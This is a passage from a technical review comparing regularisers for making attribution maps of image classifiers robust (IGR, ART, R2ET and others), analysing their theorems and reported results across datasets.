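| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ℓ2 only | 93.3% | 0.908 | 49.3 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ℓ2 and cosine | 93.0% | 0.931 | 53.4 | 48.9 |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | Natural | 79.0% | 0.790 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
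| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | Hessian penalty | 78.9% | 0.830 | 42.4 | 33.6 |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | ℓ2 only | 78.0% | 0.913 | 44.2 | 35.4 |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | ℓ2 and cosine | 78.0% | 0.942 | 45.2 | 37.0 |

The combined objective did best on every robustness measure here, but the ℓ2 term accounts for most of the gain. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the ℓ2 term raised the attacked insertion score by 11.6 points over natural training, and the cosine term added another 5.6. On ImageNet-100, the gains were 5.6 and 1.6 points. The norm penalty therefore worked well despite its loophole, and closing the loophole helped further. The main comparison does not include a model trained with the cosine term alone.

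Noise similarity is biased towards the combined method because the method's cosine term optimises almost the same quantity. Joo and colleagues also used this score to choose each method's settings from those that lost at most 1% accuracy. The attacked insertion score is better evidence because neither of the combined method's loss terms optimises it directly.

The advantage also depends on the explanation method. With layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, the ℓ2 penalty alone had slightly better insertion scores on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 (71.1 against 70.8 before the attack, and 70.3 against 69.7 after it). Joo and colleagues also tested Guided Backprop, which discards negative signals during the backward pass, and the two training methods tied at 65.1 after the attack.

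Leaving out the search makes training much faster. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it took 4.1 times as long as natural training, compared with 9 times for the Hessian penalty and 26 times for ART. Ivankay and colleagues and Boopathy and colleagues had already used Restricted ImageNet, although Joo and colleagues present their work as the first to test the robustness of explanations on a dataset larger than CIFAR-10.

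### From the angle to the ranking

Wang and Kong base their case for cosine similarity on the ranking of the features. They show three perturbed IG maps, all at an ℓ1 distance of 0.7 from the original map. The maps' Kendall's correlations with the original differ widely, and their cosine similarities follow the same pattern. The same happens in a small example with the maps (4.5, 3, 1.5) and (1.5, 2, 2.5), which are both at an ℓ1 distance of 3 from (3, 2, 1). The first has a cosine similarity of 1 with the original and a Kendall's correlation of 1, while the second has a cosine similarity of 0.83 and a Kendall's correlation of −1.

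Their integrated gradients regulariser (IGR) adds the cosine distance between two IG maps to a robust classification loss:

L(x̃) + λ (1 − cos(IG(x), IG(x̃))).

L can be the loss of ordinary adversarial training, of TRADES or of MART. TRADES adds a penalty on the difference between the model's outputs for the original and perturbed images. MART gives that penalty more weight when the model assigns the correct class a low probability. IGR reuses the perturbed images that each of these methods already generates.

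The theoretical case for IGR is a theorem about three vectors: an original attribution Y with random positive scores, and two perturbed attributions X and X′ with non-negative scores. It assumes that a sequence of steps leads from X to X′, that each step either swaps two entries or multiplies one entry by a number between 0 and 1, and that no step raises the cosine similarity with Y. The conclusion is that

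E[τ(X, Y)] ≥ E[τ(X′, Y)],

where τ is Kendall's rank correlation and the expectation is over all Y that satisfy the cosine conditions. In short, the perturbed map with the smaller angle to the original has, on average, the more similar ranking.

The proof examines each kind of step separately. Sort the features so that X is in descending order, and swap entries p and q, with p before q. The length of X does not change, so the cosine falls exactly when y_p > y_q. The pair (p, q) then goes from agreement to disagreement. Each feature i between p and q also contributes

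sign(y_p − y_i) + sign(y_i − y_q)

to the drop in Kendall's correlation. This is 2 if y_i lies between the other two scores and 0 if it does not. A swap that lowers the cosine therefore always lowers Kendall's correlation. Wang and Kong claim this only on average, but it holds for every Y.

The scaling step shrinks the largest entry x₁ until it is below x₂ but not below x₃. Only the pair (1, 2) changes order, so Kendall's correlation falls if y₁ > y₂ and rises if y₁ < y₂. If the cosine falls, then y₁ ≥ Ky₂, where K is a positive number that depends on X and the scaling factor. If K is at least 1, y₁ cannot be the smaller score. If K is below 1, y₁ can be smaller, but the condition excludes only cases where y₁ < y₂, so y₁ is still at least as likely to be the larger score. This last step relies on an assumption missing from the theorem, that either score is equally likely to be the larger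 before the condition is applied. The assumption holds when all scores come independently from one distribution.

Wang and Kong describe the extension to longer sequences as trivial, but it needs more argument. The expectation is taken under the cosine conditions of all the steps at once, and a later condition can reverse the odds in an earlier step. Suppose the step after the scaling swaps entries 1 and 2. This lowers the cosine only if y₁ < y₂, which is the case in which the scaling raised Kendall's correlation. The two changes cancel in this example, so the theorem still holds, but treating each step separately does not prove it.

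### How far the theorem applies

The theorem averages over random original maps while the perturbed maps stay fixed, but in an attack the original map is fixed and the attacker picks the perturbed one. So a perturbed map can have the higher cosine similarity and still put the features in the wrong order. For example, suppose the original map is Y = (5, 6) and the perturbed maps are (10, 9) and (4, 9). This pair meets the theorem's conditions because multiplying the first entry of (10, 9) by 0.4 gives (4, 9). The map (10, 9) has the higher cosine similarity with Y, 0.99 against 0.96, but it reverses the order of the two features, while (4, 9) preserves it.

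The assumed sequence of steps excludes some of the cases that matter most. Wang and Kong searched for such sequences in simulations and found them at least 80% of the time with up to 10 dimensions. They argue that the number of possible sequences grows quickly with the dimension, but even an MNIST image has 784 pixels. The failures may also not be a random sample. For the original map (10, 3, 2, 1), consider these perturbed maps:

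| Perturbed map | Cosine similarity | Kendall's rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1, 2, 3) | 0.96 | 0 |
| (4, 3, 2, 1) | 0.92 | 1 |

No permitted sequence of scalings and swaps leads from the first to the second. The only scaling that fits is shrinking the 10 to a 4, which does not change its rank, so the swaps would have to raise Kendall's correlation from 0 to 1. A swap can raise Kendall's correlation only by raising the cosine. The assumption therefore excludes a pair for which cosine similarity and Kendall's correlation disagree.

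Wang and Kong justify assuming non-negative scores by noting that people usually take the absolute values of attributions. But IG produces signed scores, and the IGR formula compares them without taking absolute values. The swap argument also works for signed scores, but the scaling argument does not directly apply, since shrinking a negative score towards zero moves it up the ranking.

They also ran a simulation comparing one fixed vector of 10,000 entries with 1,000 random ones. Cosine similarity and Kendall's correlation rose together, while Pearson correlation followed Kendall's less closely. This supports using cosine similarity as a substitute for Kendall's correlation on typical vectors, but it has the same limitation, since nobody chose the vectors to make the two measures disagree.

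A weaker guarantee does hold in every case. If the cosine similarity between an original map a and a perturbed map is c, two features must keep their order whenever their scores in a differ by more than

2√(1 − c) × ‖a‖₂.

When two attribution maps are scaled to length 1, the distance between them is √(2(1 − c)), where c is their cosine similarity. At c = 0.99, two pixels are guaranteed to keep their order only if their scores differ by more than a fifth of the map's length. In a map of 784 pixels, the root-mean-square score is only about 4% of that length. A high cosine similarity therefore preserves the order between a few dominant pixels and the background, but guarantees little about the order of pixels with ordinary scores.

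### Why the angle does not protect the prediction

Like Pearson correlation, cosine similarity stays at 1 when every IG score shrinks by the same factor, so it does not stop the correct class's logit from falling below another class's logit. The cosine term also does not depend on the logits of the other classes. IGR therefore supplements an adversarial loss.

Wang and Kong explain this division of labour geometrically. In their account, the cosine term controls the direction of the attribution and the adversarial loss increases its length. If all the scores are non-negative and the logit is zero for the reference input, completeness gives

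‖IG(x)‖₂ ≤ Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f_y(x),

where f_y is the logit of the correct class y. They conclude that a longer attribution implies higher classification accuracy.

That conclusion does not follow, because a longer attribution guarantees only a larger logit for the correct class, while the prediction depends on which logit is largest. If the correct class's logit rises from 5 to 8 while its rival's rises from 4 to 9, the prediction becomes wrong. Doubling all the logits doubles the length of every attribution without changing any prediction. Adversarial training also does not simply maximise the correct logit, since the cross-entropy loss depends on the differences between logits.

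The inequality also fails for signed scores. Two pixels with scores of +5 and −5 give a vector of length 7.1 and a sum of zero. If we took absolute values, the scores would no longer sum to the logit. The geometric account therefore holds only for maps without negative scores, though it is right on the basic point that direction and length can vary independently.

### Do the same neurons stay active?

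In a ReLU network, a neuron is active if its input is positive. If the original and perturbed images activate the same neurons, both lie on the same linear piece of the network and have the same input gradient. Wang and Kong argue that IGR encourages this. For a network with one hidden layer and random Gaussian weights, they derive

cos(IG(x), IG(x̃)) ≈ P(wᵀx > 0 and wᵀx̃ > 0) / √( P(wᵀx > 0) × P(wᵀx̃ > 0) ),

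where w is the weight vector of a randomly drawn neuron. They call the right-hand side activation consistency. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the two images activate the same neurons.

The derivation uses several approximations:

- Each image has a small variance, so its pixels are nearly equal. This removes the pixel values from the IG formula and leaves the gradients.
- The hidden neurons have no bias terms. Each neuron then stays active or inactive along the whole IG path from the black image.
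- The weight vectors of different neurons are nearly at right angles to each other, as random vectors are in high dimensions.
- The hidden layer is wide enough to replace sums over neurons by expectations.

The first approximation does not hold for datasets such as MNIST, where white strokes lie on a black background. It also makes the result almost trivial, because two images with nearly constant positive pixels point in nearly the same direction. They therefore activate the same neurons whatever the weights are, and both sides of the formula are close to 1.

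The random weights are also a problem. For a Gaussian w, the activation consistency equals 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two images, so it depends only on the images and training could not change it. Training changes activation consistency by making the weights non-random, which the formula does not cover. The extension to deep networks by stacking layers is also a suggestion without a proof.

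Wang and Kong found that activation consistency on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 was higher with IGR than without it for all three base methods. The increase was largest for TRADES, which also gained most in attribution robustness. It was small for ordinary adversarial training on MNIST, from 0.40 to 0.43, and for MART on Fashion-MNIST, from 0.67 to 0.69. In both cases the top-k intersection fell slightly, so a small rise in consistency is not enough to make attributions more robust.

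### Effects on accuracy

Wang and Kong measured accuracy on unperturbed images and under three attacks: the single-step fast gradient sign method, 20-step PGD, and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which optimises a different loss. The maximum perturbation was 0.3 on the two MNIST datasets and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Each cell below gives the accuracy without IGR, then with it.

| Dataset | Base method | Unperturbed images | PGD, 20 steps |
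|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary adversarial | 99.43% → 99.51% | 99.25% → 99.32% |
| MNIST | TRADES | 99.40% → 99.40% | 99.21% → 99.26% |
| MNIST | MART | 99.39% → 99.51% | 99.09% → 99.28% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary adversarial | 89.75% → 80.98% | 74.69% → 76.79% |
| Fashion-MNIST | TRADES | 78.82% → 80.61% | 75.94% → 76.89% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MART | 79.43% → 81.51% | 77.91% → 79.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary adversarial | 73.09% → 73.69% | 37.56% → 38.21% |
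| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 81.33% → 81.65% | 55.02% → 54.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 78.97% → 79.27% | 56.05% → 56.47% |

Accuracy under attack rose in every comparison except TRADES on CIFAR-10 under PGD. Wang and Kong treat this gain as a side effect and leave the explanation to future work. They also report that accuracy on unperturbed images improved in seven of nine cases, and conclude that IGR does not sacrifice it.

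The one loss is much larger than any of the gains. On Fashion-MNIST, adding IGR to ordinary adversarial training reduced accuracy on unperturbed images from 89.75% to 80.98%, almost 9 points, while raising accuracy under PGD by about 2 points. No improvement elsewhere exceeds 2.1 points, and accuracy fell by an average of 0.4 points over the nine cases. However, the model without IGR is unusual, since the other five Fashion-MNIST models all score between 78% and 82%. It may have reached a different balance between accuracy and robustness, in which case some of the fall reflects that one training run more than the regulariser. Repeated runs would help to settle this, but Wang and Kong give a single figure for each model.

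Some of the attacks also seem weak. With MART and IGR on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was higher under the fast gradient sign method (82.13%) than without any attack (81.51%), so the attack was not finding damaging perturbations. On MNIST, PGD reduced the adversarially trained model's accuracy by less than 0.2 points, whereas Chen and colleagues and Ivankay and colleagues both measured accuracy of about 92–93% at the same ε. Small gains under these attacks are therefore limited evidence that IGR makes predictions more robust.

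### Comparing the gradient with the image

Singh and colleagues' method, ART, also uses cosine similarity but compares each gradient with the image itself. This comparison is motivated by the bound introduced earlier, which implies that if a gradient stays close to the image throughout the ball, it cannot change much.

Let g_y be the input gradient of the correct class's logit and g_w that of the wrong class with the highest logit. ART measures distance as d(g, x) = 1 − cos(g, x) and trains with the triplet loss

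log(1 + exp(−[d(g_w, x) − d(g_y, x)])).

A triplet loss compares an anchor with one example that should be close to it and another that should be far away. Here the anchor is the image, and the loss falls as g_y turns towards it and g_w turns away.

The loss does not directly minimise the bound, which uses the ordinary distance between gradient and image. A gradient that points exactly along the image but is 100 times as long has a cosine distance of zero and a large ordinary distance. Singh and colleagues note that the two kinds of distance correspond for vectors of length 1. With every vector scaled to that length, the same argument shows that the direction of the gradient changes by at most

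2 max √(2 d(g_y(x + δ), x + δ))

plus the change in the direction of the image. Two vectors of length 1 can never be more than 2 apart, so this limit has no force until the cosine similarity between gradient and image exceeds 0.5 throughout the ball.

Even a low loss does not guarantee such a similarity, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two distances. For example, the loss is 0.31 if g_y points along the image and g_w is at right angles to it, but also if g_y is at right angles to the image and g_w points opposite to the image. Singh and colleagues found that ART increased the similarity between gradient and image on CIFAR-10, so training does have the intended effect, but the bound alone does not explain the robustness they measured.

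The main tests used IG maps and IFIA with ε = 8/255 on 1,000 random test images per dataset. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers from street photographs.

| Dataset | Training | Top-k intersection | Kendall's rank correlation | Accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Natural | 40.25% | 0.4917 | 95.26% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary adversarial | 69.00% | 0.7227 | 87.32% | 44.07% |
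| CIFAR-10 | ART | 92.90% | 0.9176 | 89.84% | 37.58% |
| SVHN | Natural | 60.43% | 0.5650 | 95.66% | 0.00% |
| SVHN | Ordinary adversarial | 39.67% | 0.5556 | 92.84% | 50.12% |
| SVHN | ART | 61.37% | 0.7260 | 95.47% | 43.56% |
| GTSRB | Natural | 68.74% | 0.7648 | 99.43% | 19.90% |
| GTSRB | Ordinary adversarial | 86.13% | 0.8842 | 98.36% | 87.49% |
| GTSRB | ART | 91.96% | 0.8934 | 98.47% | 84.66% |
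| Flower | Natural | 38.22% | 0.5643 | 93.91% | 0.00% |
| Flower | Ordinary adversarial | 80.84% | 0.8414 | 92.64% | 69.85% |
| Flower | ART | 79.84% | 0.8487 | 93.21% | 33.08% |

ART's clearest success was on CIFAR-10, where its top-k intersection was 24 points higher than ordinary adversarial training's. On Flower the two methods were about equal. On SVHN, ordinary adversarial training kept far fewer of the top pixels in place than natural training. ART beat natural training by less than 1 point on this measure, although its Kendall's correlation was much higher. ART was more accurate than ordinary adversarial training on unperturbed images in all four cases, but less accurate under attack.

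Much of ART's lead over earlier attribution defences on GTSRB comes from the network. Singh and colleagues compare ART's 91.96% with the 74.81% that Chen and colleagues reported for IG-NORM on a smaller network, a gap of about 17 points. On Singh and colleagues' own network, ordinary adversarial training already reached 86.13%, so ART's lead under the same conditions is about 6 points.

On CIFAR-10, ART also resisted targeted attacks better than ordinary adversarial training did. Singh and colleagues tried to replace the IG map of each of 1,000 images with the map of another image. ART kept 70.64% of the top pixels in place, and ordinary adversarial training kept 31.81%. When they attacked input gradients with IFIA, the figures were 76.07% and 54.80%. For GradSHAP, which averages gradients over several reference inputs, the figures were much closer, at 48.31% and 45.05%.

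They also used the maps to locate birds in CUB-200 photographs by drawing a box around the high-scored region. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the area the two covered together. With input gradients on a ResNet-50, ART located 82.65% of the birds, compared with 50.20% for natural training and 66.73% for ordinary adversarial training. With the coarser class activation maps (CAM), ART scored 58.87%, slightly below natural training at 60.37%. The large improvement appeared in the input gradient, which ART trains to resemble the image. Such a gradient can outline a bird well even if the classifier relies on only part of it, so the localisation test does not distinguish a more faithful map from one that mostly copies the picture.

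## Which measure works best when they are compared directly?

Norms, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity are all substitutes for a ranking that gradient descent cannot train on. The table shows how each one differs from that ranking by comparing an original attribution, g = (4, 3, 2, 1), with four perturbed attributions.

| Perturbed attribution | ℓ1 distance | Kendall's rank correlation | Pearson correlation | Cosine similarity |
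|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.5, 1, 0.5), half of g | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 4, 1, 2) | 4 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| (14, 13, 12, 11), g plus 10 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| (100, 3, 2, 1) | 96 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Of the four maps, only (3, 4, 1, 2) changes the order of the features, yet it has the smallest ℓ1 distance from g. Scaling every map to a sum of 1 first reduces the halved map's distance to 0, but (3, 4, 1, 2) is still closer to g than (100, 3, 2, 1), at 0.40 against 1.09. Cosine similarity also scores (3, 4, 1, 2) higher than (100, 3, 2, 1), and it lowers the score of g plus 10 even though adding 10 leaves the ranking unchanged.

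Pearson correlation and Kendall's correlation both give (3, 4, 1, 2) the lowest value in the table, but they disagree about a milder reordering. The vector (4, 3, 1, 2), which swaps only the last two features, has a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with g. That is slightly above the 0.79 of (100, 3, 2, 1), which keeps every feature in the same rank. None of these trainable measures reproduces the ranking, so only experiments can show which of them protects it best.

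### Thirteen models under one attack

Wang and Kong trained models with all three kinds of objective and attacked the models' IG maps with the same 200-step version of IFIA. They used a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with ε = 0.3 and k = 100, and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and k = 1,000. They attacked each image five times and averaged the scores. The percentages cannot be compared across datasets, because a random map would keep about 13% of the top 100 values on MNIST and about 33% of the top 1,000 on CIFAR-10.

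Each cell below gives the top-k intersection followed by Kendall's correlation. The second column shows what each method maximises when generating perturbed training images. "Loss" means the classification loss.

| Training | Search maximises | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | No search | 32.21% / 0.0955 | 42.83% / 0.1884 | 46.71% / 0.1662 |
| IG-NORM | ℓ1 norm of IG | 36.13% / 0.1562 | 51.84% / 0.3446 | 74.49% / 0.5811 |
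| IG-SUM-NORM | Loss and ℓ1 norm of IG | 41.53% / 0.2240 | 57.27% / 0.4097 | 78.70% / 0.6901 |
| AdvAAT | Loss and Pearson loss | 51.74% / 0.3791 | 73.62% / 0.5810 | 72.11% / 0.5484 |
| ART | Triplet loss | 30.38% / 0.1439 | 31.71% / 0.2079 | 70.44% / 0.6875 |
| SSR | No search | 38.77% / 0.1650 | 60.40% / 0.4321 | 71.20% / 0.5498 |
| Ordinary adversarial | Loss | 34.35% / 0.1846 | 32.00% / 0.1516 | 72.21% / 0.5578 |
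| Ordinary adversarial + IGR | Loss | 33.40% / 0.1582 | 53.36% / 0.3750 | 73.37% / 0.5775 |
| TRADES | Difference between outputs | 36.37% / 0.2127 | 57.01% / 0.2582 | 78.28% / 0.6903 |
| TRADES + Pearson loss | Not stated | 52.04% / 0.4315 | 79.15% / 0.5794 | 71.30% / 0.5239 |
| TRADES + IGR | Difference between outputs | 56.13% / 0.4537 | 80.62% / 0.6565 | 80.26% / 0.6940 |
| MART | Loss | 32.50% / 0.1261 | 58.57% / 0.4262 | 76.11% / 0.6192 |
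| MART + IGR | Loss | 37.34% / 0.1854 | 57.97% / 0.4317 | 76.56% / 0.6328 |

TRADES with IGR, the cosine regulariser, scores best in all six comparisons. On the two MNIST datasets, it keeps 20 to 24 percentage points more of the top pixels in place than TRADES alone. On CIFAR-10 the gain is only 2 points, and Kendall's correlation is almost the same for TRADES with IGR (0.6940), TRADES alone (0.6903) and IG-SUM-NORM (0.6901). The difference of 0.0037 between TRADES with IGR and TRADES alone means that about two more pairs in every thousand keep their order.

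In Wang and Kong's results, adding IGR lowers both scores for ordinary adversarial training on MNIST and slightly lowers top-k intersection for MART on Fashion-MNIST, although they conclude that it improves both scores for every base method. About 90% of the total improvement in top-k intersection comes from three of the nine pairings of dataset and base method: TRADES on MNIST, TRADES on Fashion-MNIST, and ordinary adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST.

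### Is it the measure or the base loss?

The closest thing to a direct test of cosine similarity against Pearson correlation is the pair of TRADES models. The cosine model's top-k intersection is higher by 4.1 points on MNIST, 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST and 9.0 on CIFAR-10. Most of the CIFAR-10 gap arises because adding the Pearson loss to TRADES lowers top-k intersection by 7 points, while adding IGR raises it by 2.

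The two regularisers may also differ in strength. The Pearson loss includes a factor of ½, so with the same weight λ, IGR's cosine penalty would be about twice as large on signed IG maps with a small mean, where the two measures nearly agree. Wang and Kong do not give λ for either model, so doubling the weight of the Pearson loss might close part of the gap.

The cosine regulariser, IGR, does much worse when the base is ordinary adversarial training. IG-SUM-NORM, which also trains on the full adversarial loss, beats this combination on all six scores, including by 8 points of top-k intersection on MNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10. AdvAAT beats the combination by 18 points on MNIST and 20 on Fashion-MNIST but trails it by 1 point on CIFAR-10. Wang and Kong did not combine TRADES with a norm penalty, so their results do not show whether cosine similarity would still beat a norm if both had that stronger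 base.

The base loss itself has a large effect. Replacing ordinary adversarial training with TRADES, without any attribution term, raises the top-k intersection on Fashion-MNIST from 32.00% to 57.01%, a larger gain than adding IGR to ordinary adversarial training gives. On CIFAR-10, switching to TRADES adds 6 points, while IGR adds at most 2. Much of the lead that TRADES with IGR has over the older attribution defences on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from TRADES, which scores 78.28% on its own.

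### The effect of the search

Changing the base method also changes the images on which IGR computes its penalty. Ordinary adversarial training and MART search for images that raise the classification loss. TRADES searches for images that change the model's outputs as much as possible, whether or not they raise the loss for the correct label. The TRADES images may be better at exposing unstable attributions.

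The scores fit this explanation. With IGR, the two methods that search on the classification loss reach 33% and 37% on MNIST, while TRADES reaches 56%. On Fashion-MNIST, they reach 53% and 58%, while TRADES reaches 81%. However, TRADES also trains the network with a different loss, so its higher scores could come from that loss instead of the images.

On MNIST, AdvAAT, which searches for damaged attributions directly, keeps 51.74% of the top pixels, and TRADES with the Pearson loss keeps 52.04%, so the base training method hardly matters for this loss. For IGR on the same dataset, the base makes a difference of 23 points. AdvAAT and ordinary adversarial training with IGR differ by 18 points, although their objectives are similar, since both add an angle between IG maps to the adversarial loss. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity are so close on signed MNIST maps that the choice between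 them is unlikely to explain this gap, so the cause is probably the search or the weight λ.

A direct test would give IGR the dedicated search that Wang and Kong skipped. A full experiment would train 18 models, one for each combination of three measures (norm, Pearson and cosine), three base losses (ordinary adversarial training, TRADES and MART) and two kinds of search (reused images and a dedicated search for attribution changes). The table contains only six of these combinations. At most, it shows that the combination of TRADES, its usual search and the cosine regulariser did better than the alternatives that Wang and Kong trained.

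### How large must a difference be?

The comparison has no standard deviations or confidence intervals. Averaging over five attacks on each image reduces the noise from the attack, but it does not show how much the result would change if Wang and Kong trained the network again. The average also somewhat overstates every model's robustness, because a real attacker could run the attack five times and keep the most damaging image.

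When Ivankay and colleagues tried different starting weights, the top-k intersection of the adversarially trained model varied almost fourfold, which gives a rough idea of the run-to-run variation missing from the comparison. Repeated runs with IG and one standard initialisation scheme might vary less, but the cosine regulariser's lead over the Pearson loss, 4.1 points on MNIST and 1.5 points on Fashion-MNIST, could still easily change with the starting weights. The gains of 20 points or more are harder to attribute to chance.

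Training several models with each method, using the same set of starting weights for every method, would compare the measures better than running more attacks on one model. It would also show whether a method occasionally fails, which a single average hides.

### Why do scores differ between papers?

The same method can score very differently in different studies. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues measured a top-k intersection of 72.45% and a Kendall's correlation of 0.3111 for IG-SUM-NORM, while Wang and Kong measured 41.53% and 0.2240. For AdvAAT, Ivankay and colleagues measured 77% and 0.73, while Wang and Kong measured 51.74% and 0.3791.

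Wang and Kong's longer attack, deeper network and larger k could explain the drop for AdvAAT. On Fashion-MNIST, they also allowed perturbations three times as large (ε = 0.3 instead of 0.1).

The drop for IG-SUM-NORM is more surprising, because both studies used k = 100 and 200 steps. Their handling of repeated attacks doesn't explain it, because Chen and colleagues kept the attack with the lowest Kendall's correlation out of three, which should give lower scores than Wang and Kong's average over five. Chen and colleagues also scored only correctly classified images, but their models classify more than 98% of MNIST images correctly, so this cannot matter much. The drop could still come from the network, the training schedule or details of the attack, such as the step size or the softplus setting.

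Comparing each method with ordinary adversarial training in the same study removes some of these differences. The table shows each method's gain in top-k intersection over this baseline, in percentage points, first in the paper that introduced the method and then in Wang and Kong's comparison.

| Method and dataset | Gain in the original paper | Gain in the 2022 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| IG-SUM-NORM, MNIST | 9.9 | 7.2 |
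| IG-SUM-NORM, Fashion-MNIST | 26.0 | 25.3 |
| AdvAAT, MNIST | 25 | 17.4 |
| AdvAAT, Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 41.6 |
| AdvAAT, CIFAR-10 | 24 | −0.1 |
| ART, CIFAR-10 | 23.9 | −1.8 |

IG-SUM-NORM's gains are similar in both studies, although its scores were 15 to 31 points lower in the second. The gains of AdvAAT and ART on CIFAR-10 disappear in the second study, except that ART keeps part of its original advantage in Kendall's correlation (0.6875 against 0.5578 for ordinary adversarial training).

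The Fashion-MNIST gains depend on an unusual baseline. In Wang and Kong's tests, ordinary adversarial training keeps fewer top pixels in place than natural training (32.00% against 42.83%), while Chen and colleagues and Ivankay and colleagues both found the opposite. The adversarially trained model also has unusually high accuracy on unperturbed images. A more typical baseline would have reduced AdvAAT's 41.6-point gain and IGR's 21-point gain, and the close agreement for IG-SUM-NORM on this dataset may be partly a coincidence.

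Wang and Kong also had to train the older methods on new networks. The best weight and learning rate for a method can change with the network, and researchers have the most practice tuning their own methods. The results don't show that Wang and Kong tuned the older methods poorly, but two large gains disappeared on CIFAR-10, so the tuning is worth checking before treating the comparison as a final ranking.

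### Training on ranking margins

Another approach trains directly on the gaps between scores instead of comparing whole maps. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Ranking Explanations*, motivate this with two perturbed versions of an image. One version's map was at an ℓ2 distance of 0.10 from the original map and kept 92% of the top 50 features in place, while the other's was closer, at 0.07, but kept only 36%. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, a longer paper on the same method, extends the objection to cosine similarity, Pearson correlation and Kendall's correlation, because they all use every feature and can be high even when the top features have changed.

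Their method, R2ET, starts from the gap between two features,

h(x, i, j) = Iᵢ(x) − Iⱼ(x),

where I is the input gradient of the predicted class's probability and the features are in descending order of score, so every gap with i < j is positive on the original image. The attacker wants to make some of these gaps negative. The "ranking thickness" of a pair is the probability that feature i stays ahead of feature j at a random point on the line between x and a random nearby input. This probability depends on a yes-or-no comparison and so has the same problem as Kendall's correlation in training. Chen, Guo and colleagues replace it with the average gap along the line and bound that average from below by

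h(x, i, j) − (ε/2) ‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖₂,

where Hᵢ is the gradient of the i-th score with respect to the input, which is a row of the input Hessian. A pair is therefore safer if its gap is large or if a perturbation moves both scores in the same way. The bound uses the Hessian at x alone, so it is exact only if the scores change linearly within the ball. The factor of ½ comes from averaging over the line. At the far end of the line the gap can shrink by twice as much, so a positive average does not rule out a change of order there.

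The training objective rewards large gaps between the top k features and the rest, and penalises curvature:

L(x) − λ₁ Σ h(x, i, j) + λ₂ ‖H(x)‖₂, with the sum over i ≤ k and j > k.

Every term in the objective uses the original image, so training doesn't require searching for a perturbed one. Chen, Guo and colleagues connect the objective to adversarial training by rewriting it as a min-max problem in which each pair of features has its own perturbation, although a real attacker must use one perturbation for all pairs.

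For k = 100 and the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image, the sum has 297,200 pairs. R2ET therefore compares only about k pairs on either side of the border between the top k and the rest. The R2ET-mm variant picks the pairs with the smallest gaps.

Comparing only pairs near the border also gives a single very large score less influence than it has in the full sum. With k = 2, the full sum of gaps is 8 for g = (4, 3, 2, 1). In the perturbed map (100, 2, 3, 1), the third feature has replaced the second in the top two, but the sum rises to 196 because the first score is so large. The sum also depends on the scale of the scores. Halving every score in g reduces it to 4 without changing the ranking, while adding 10 to every score leaves it at 8.

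When the scores are non-negative and sum to 1, the full sum equals nS − k, where n is the number of features and S is the total score of the top k. Increasing this sum only concentrates the map on its top features. The contrastive term in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* has a similar effect.

### Does the margin term help?

Chen, Guo and colleagues tested R2ET with an attack called ERAttack, which minimises the same sum of gaps. For a non-negative map scaled to sum to 1, the top-k version of IFIA has the same objective. A second attack maximised the ℓ2 distance between the maps and was much weaker on some data. On a naturally trained model for ADHD, a dataset of brain networks, it left 81.1% of the top features in place, while ERAttack left 45.5%. A defence tested only with an ℓ2 attack can therefore look far more robust than it is.

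The table gives the top-k intersection under ERAttack. Adult, Bank and COMPAS are tabular datasets with few features, and BP is another brain-network dataset. "Single-step adversarial" is a fast form of adversarial training, and "curvature only" is an estimated Hessian penalty without the margin term.

| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD | BP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
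| Natural | 87.6% | 83.0% | 84.2% | 59.0% | 66.5% | 45.5% | 69.4% |
| Softplus network | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.5% | 62.9% | 67.2% | 42.5% | 68.7% |
| Single-step adversarial | 68.4% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 56.0% | 61.6% | 59.4% | 72.0% |
| Curvature only | 87.1% | 78.4% | 82.6% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 58.2% | 75.0% |
| Margin only | 97.5% | 100.0% | 91.0% | 82.8% | 67.3% | 60.7% | 70.9% |
| R2ET (both) | 92.1% | 80.4% | 92.0% | 85.7% | 75.0% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
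| R2ET-mm (both) | 87.8% | 75.1% | 82.1% | 85.3% | 78.0% | 58.8% | 73.8% |

R2ET's clearest success is on ADHD, where it beats the curvature penalty alone by 13 points. On MNIST, adding the margin term to the curvature penalty raises the score by only half a point. On CIFAR-10, R2ET scores 2 points lower than the penalty alone, although R2ET-mm scores 1 point higher. The curvature penalty has the highest score on BP, but its clean AUC (a measure of how well the model separates the classes) is 4.6% lower than R2ET-mm's.

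On Bank, R2ET does worse than natural training, while the margin term alone keeps all the top features in place. Chen, Guo and colleagues suggest that wider gaps are enough when there are few features to keep in order, and that the curvature penalty then hurts by shrinking them. With many features, they expect both terms to be needed. The CIFAR-10 results only partly fit this explanation, since the margin term alone reaches 77.7% there if it uses the smallest gaps.

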